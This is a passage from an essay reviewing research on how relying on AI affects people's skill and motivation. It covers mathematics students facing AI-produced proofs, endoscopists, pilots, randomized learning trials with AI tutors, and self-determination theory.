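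The answers also reflect concerns about both purpose and employment. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet over 60 per cent of AI users paid for it themselves. About 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. DeepTech attributes this spending mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. If universities rewarded something other than papers, some of these people might recover their enthusiasm.

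Undergraduates can change direction more easily. *What should we tell our students?* (Lozano-Robledo, 2026) quotes one who asked whether mathematics would still have room for people with passion but no exceptional talent, and who felt "lost in life completely". Lozano-Robledo advises students to keep calm and carry on, and warns that AI companies have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do. But he fears losing an entire generation, because students who were heading for graduate school a year ago are now considering careers as far from mathematics as law.

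The hopeful plans also depend on those students. The anonymous student asks how anyone will learn to recognise a promising idea or direct research without spending years failing at hard problems. Braverman and Tao want to rely on mathematicians' judgement, but today's professors have that judgement because they trained when nobody could ask a machine for the lemma. If AI does weaken that training, the community may take on the job of deciding what matters and then lose the ability to do it some decades later.

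Future students might be less discouraged than these ones. Everyone in the survey chose mathematics when people still proved the theorems. A child who is ten now will decide whether to study it knowing that machines do most of the proving, and may be drawn to understanding, teaching or exploring with AI. Shin Jin-seo built his Go career after AlphaGo by exploring with AI. Mathematics would then still attract students, but they would be different people, and this would do little to comfort the anonymous student.

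The number of people who apply to begin a mathematics PhD in autumn 2027 will be the first good measure of how many still want one. Admissions figures mostly show how many places universities can afford. Dartmouth's deadline would have been 15 December 2026, less than four weeks after the Riemann proof, so many of this year's applicants will have had to decide before anyone could tell them what the proof contains.

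## What relying on AI does to skill and motivation

A student who starts a mathematics doctorate now will train with an AI that can supply almost any lemma on request. Researchers have begun to run experiments on programmers and students that partly test whether people still learn under such conditions. Others have studied doctors who worked with AI and then had to work without it.

*Deskilling* refers both to experts losing a skill because they stop practising it and to beginners failing to acquire it because a machine does the task for them. Experts can usually regain the skill with practice, but beginners would have to learn it from scratch. People can also keep a skill but lose interest in using it, which a test of ability might not reveal.

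### Doctors and pilots

In a colonoscopy, a specialist called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that draws a box around possible polyps on the screen. A common measure of endoscopists' skill is how often they find at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous polyp.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too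 much on the software, Fortune (2025) reported. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in season or patient mix could also explain the fall.

A later Norwegian trial didn't find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after it was withdrawn. The true later rate could have been anywhere from about 23 to 31 per cent, so a small loss is still possible. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI, but their rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their starting rate.

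Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegians had stopped and may have gone back to searching the whole screen. The software also hadn't improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they had little reason to rely on it. Pedersen and colleagues mention a Japanese study that found no decline in unaided detection over three years, but the experience doctors gained in that time may have hidden a loss. Together, these studies suggest a lapse of attention that may be temporary, and they show little sign of lasting loss of skill.

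Pilots have long flown with automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised, but many had trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. Physical skills may therefore last longer than the habit of thinking ahead, which people most need when they take over from a machine.

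### Beginners who learn with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, but it didn't save them a significant amount of time. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers working without AI had typically run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with it, and they probably learned from fixing them.

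Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
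| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The last three groups averaged about 69 per cent, so they learned roughly as much as the programmers without AI. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

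Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that teachers had set up to give hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. Students who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher during practice than those with only books and notes, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127 per cent and had no clear effect on exam scores.

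A university course on mathematical proofs showed a milder version of this gap between practice and exams. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes how 75 randomly chosen students got access to AI help before their 78 classmates did. Their homework marks rose by about 2.6 points, but they did no better in an exam taken without AI.

The most alarming recent result is also one of the hardest to interpret. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, published in October 2026, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, it lowered them by 0.29, though this estimate is less certain.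 Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, quizzes and other activities.

However, Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 per cent of the students who had access to the tutor ever used it. If it harmed only its users, each would have had to lose about two standard deviations (0.29 divided by 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 3 per cent of the class. The tutor also did little tutoring, since only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one. Differences between the instructors, or changes in how they taught, seem more likely to explain the result than the tutor's effect on its users.

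Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors to build AI tools for their own courses, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients for students to interview. The trial covered about 7,200 students, and scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59, and the instructors had technical help that most teachers lack. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish study, so the difference in results is hard to attribute to researchers' enthusiasm for AI.

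Even an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and the gain was still there a week later. Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. So harm to learning, which the better-known Turkish study found, isn't the usual result.

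Limiting access to AI doesn't always help students learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some students an AI tutor throughout their study time and made others read on their own first. Both groups earned money for doing well on an exam, and those with unrestricted access did better.

Differences in incentives may explain much of this disagreement. Fischer and colleagues' students earned money by learning, so they had a reason to ask for explanations. Shen and Tamkin's programmers received $150 regardless of their quiz scores and had instructions to finish as fast as possible. None of these trials compared the two kinds of incentive directly, but if incentives matter this much, skills that nobody pays for are at risk even when AI can teach them very well, because people with no reason to learn can use it to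 avoid learning.

### Why people want to do difficult things

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, is an account of what gives people reasons of their own. It holds that people need three things from what they do:

- competence, the sense of being effective and getting better;
- autonomy, the sense of acting by choice;
- connection to other people, which the theory calls relatedness.

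When an activity meets these needs, people tend to do it for its own sake, which is called *intrinsic motivation*. In a 1971 experiment, Deci gave students an absorbing block puzzle and paid some for each solution. He later stopped paying, left the room and had an observer time how long they carried on. The students he had paid lost some of their interest, while those he had never paid did not. On this theory, losing a wage needn't destroy interest in a skill, and might even restore some of it.

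According to the theory, people can feel competent even if nobody needs the result and a machine could do better. A pianist can feel competent because she plays a piece better than she did last month. AI could support that feeling by explaining her mistakes, or weaken it by leaving her unsure how much of a result is her own. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews in which junior software developers described both effects. One called AI a personal tutor, and another said that it sometimes feels as if "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well".

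People may hand work over to avoid effort, since they usually choose the easier of two tasks if the reward is the same. But effort can also add value, according to evidence collected in *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht and colleagues, 2018). In one experiment by Michael Norton and colleagues (2012), beginners who folded origami cranes and frogs bid about 23 cents for their own clumsy work, while other people would pay only 5 cents for it. In related experiments, the extra value disappeared when builders couldn't finish or had to take apart what they had made.

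This implies that AI can make effort more or less rewarding, depending on how much of the job it does. A person who has AI do the whole job has nothing of her own to be proud of, but one who would have given up without its help gets to finish something and value it.

People can also learn to like effort. Georgia Clay and colleagues (2022) rewarded some participants for how hard they worked on a mental task rather than how well they did. Those participants later chose harder arithmetic problems, even though nobody was paying them for effort any more. Someone who has always had an easier way to get the result may never learn to like effort.

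### Boredom and giving up after using AI

Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people return to working alone after using AI. In four online experiments with more than 3,500 participants, some people used AI for a writing task, such as a performance review, and everyone then did a different task without help. The AI users produced better work on the first task but had no advantage on the second. On average, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent between the tasks and their boredom rose by 20 per cent.

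Participants also felt more in control when they went back to working alone, so a loss of autonomy can't explain why the second task bored them. It probably seemed slow compared with using AI. The experiments don't show how long the boredom lasts, or whether people would feel it about work they had chosen.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people give up, which is better evidence of motivation than what they say about it. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text. Some had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three questions. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped 8 per cent of those questions and got 76 per cent right, compared with 1 per cent and 89 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout.

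The results for fractions were weaker. The first experiment had a flaw: AI may have helped people with poor arithmetic pass a check that excluded such people from the group without AI. A second experiment fixed this, and people who had used AI still gave fewer correct answers, but the overall difference in how many problems they skipped could have been due to chance. People who said they had mainly asked AI for answers skipped the most, while those who had asked for hints skipped no more than people without AI.

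Grace Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect every task to be that quick, and they may not find out what they can do if they never struggle alone. Both are plausible, but participants earned the same whether they answered or skipped, so skipping a dull fraction problem may have been sensible. Losing the assistant without warning may also have annoyed them.

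One trial suggests that people can also lose interest when someone else relies on AI. When researchers gave teachers an AI assistant, students found the classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important, as Barshay (2026) reported in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. Students of weaker teachers also did worse in their final exams, according to FutureEd. The lessons may have been duller, or the students may have noticed their teacher putting in less effort and done the same.

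### Skills for a wage and skills for pleasure

Nearly all the participants in these experiments worked on tasks that somebody else had set, such as fractions and performance reviews, which people rarely do for enjoyment. The philosophical argument from motivation is that people will stop making an effort once they can get results more easily. That argument is about people's lives in general, but these studies test it only on the kinds of task where it is most likely to hold.

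An amateur guitarist has no reason to stop practising when a machine plays better, and professional Go players improved by studying with AI. But if a hospital gives a radiologist's job of reading scans to a machine, she loses the practice as well as the pay, and she can't easily read scans at home.

The skills most at risk are perhaps those people learned because daily life required them, such as writing a clear letter, estimating a bill or finding the way across a city. People seldom practise these for their own sake, but other pursuits depend on them. Grace Liu and colleagues note that a child who hasn't mastered fractions can't go on to algebra. That child would never find out whether she liked algebra.

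### Reasons to keep some skills anyway

Besides pleasure, one reason to maintain a skill that machines have overtaken is that somebody may have to check the machines' work. The programmers who used AI did worst at finding faults, which is the skill a checker needs most. Human checkers may eventually introduce more errors than they catch, as in chess, but machines may remain unreliable in some parts of a job long after they are excellent in others.

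Emergencies are a more lasting reason to maintain human skills. The US Naval Academy began teaching officers to navigate by the stars again in 2015, after years without the course, because an enemy could jam or hack satellite navigation. Navigating with a sextant is far less accurate than using satellites, but in an emergency it only has to be better than nothing. A hospital or power company could likewise decide which tasks it must be able to do when its systems fail, and pay some of its staff to practise them.

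People also need some understanding to consent to what machines recommend. A patient whose AI doctor proposes an operation can ask it to explain the risks, but she needs to know enough to notice if it hasn't mentioned the option of waiting. Voters deciding whether to let AI run a pension system face a similar problem, which is partly why Braverman wants mathematically trained people throughout government. A few specialists can maintain emergency skills for everyone, but nobody can give informed consent for a competent adult who hasn't asked them to. This is a reason to keep teaching everyone basic arithmetic, reading and science.

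### What a longer study should track

Grace Liu's participants used AI for about 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's for at most 35. Even the university trials measured learning over single terms, whereas a surgeon or a violinist trains for more than a decade. AI companies have years of usage records, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records show people using abilities they already have, and reveal much less about whether they are acquiring new ones.

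A better study would follow beginners for at least five years. Some would be learning a skill for a job and others one they had chosen for pleasure, such as a language or an instrument. Researchers would need to measure:

- how well people perform without AI, both immediately and after months without practice;
- how quickly a lapsed skill comes back, which would separate rusty experts from people who never learned;
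- whether they can find errors in an AI's work, and how accurately they judge their own ability;
- how much they practise when nobody asks them to, which is the measure Deci used;
- whether they still enjoy the activity, and whether they take up harder versions of it.

Keeping a comparison group away from AI for that long would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of participants used AI when they were supposed to work without it, and about 25 per cent did so in the next one despite stricter warnings. Researchers would probably do better to let everyone use AI and randomly assign them to different versions, such as one that answers immediately and one that first asks what they have tried.
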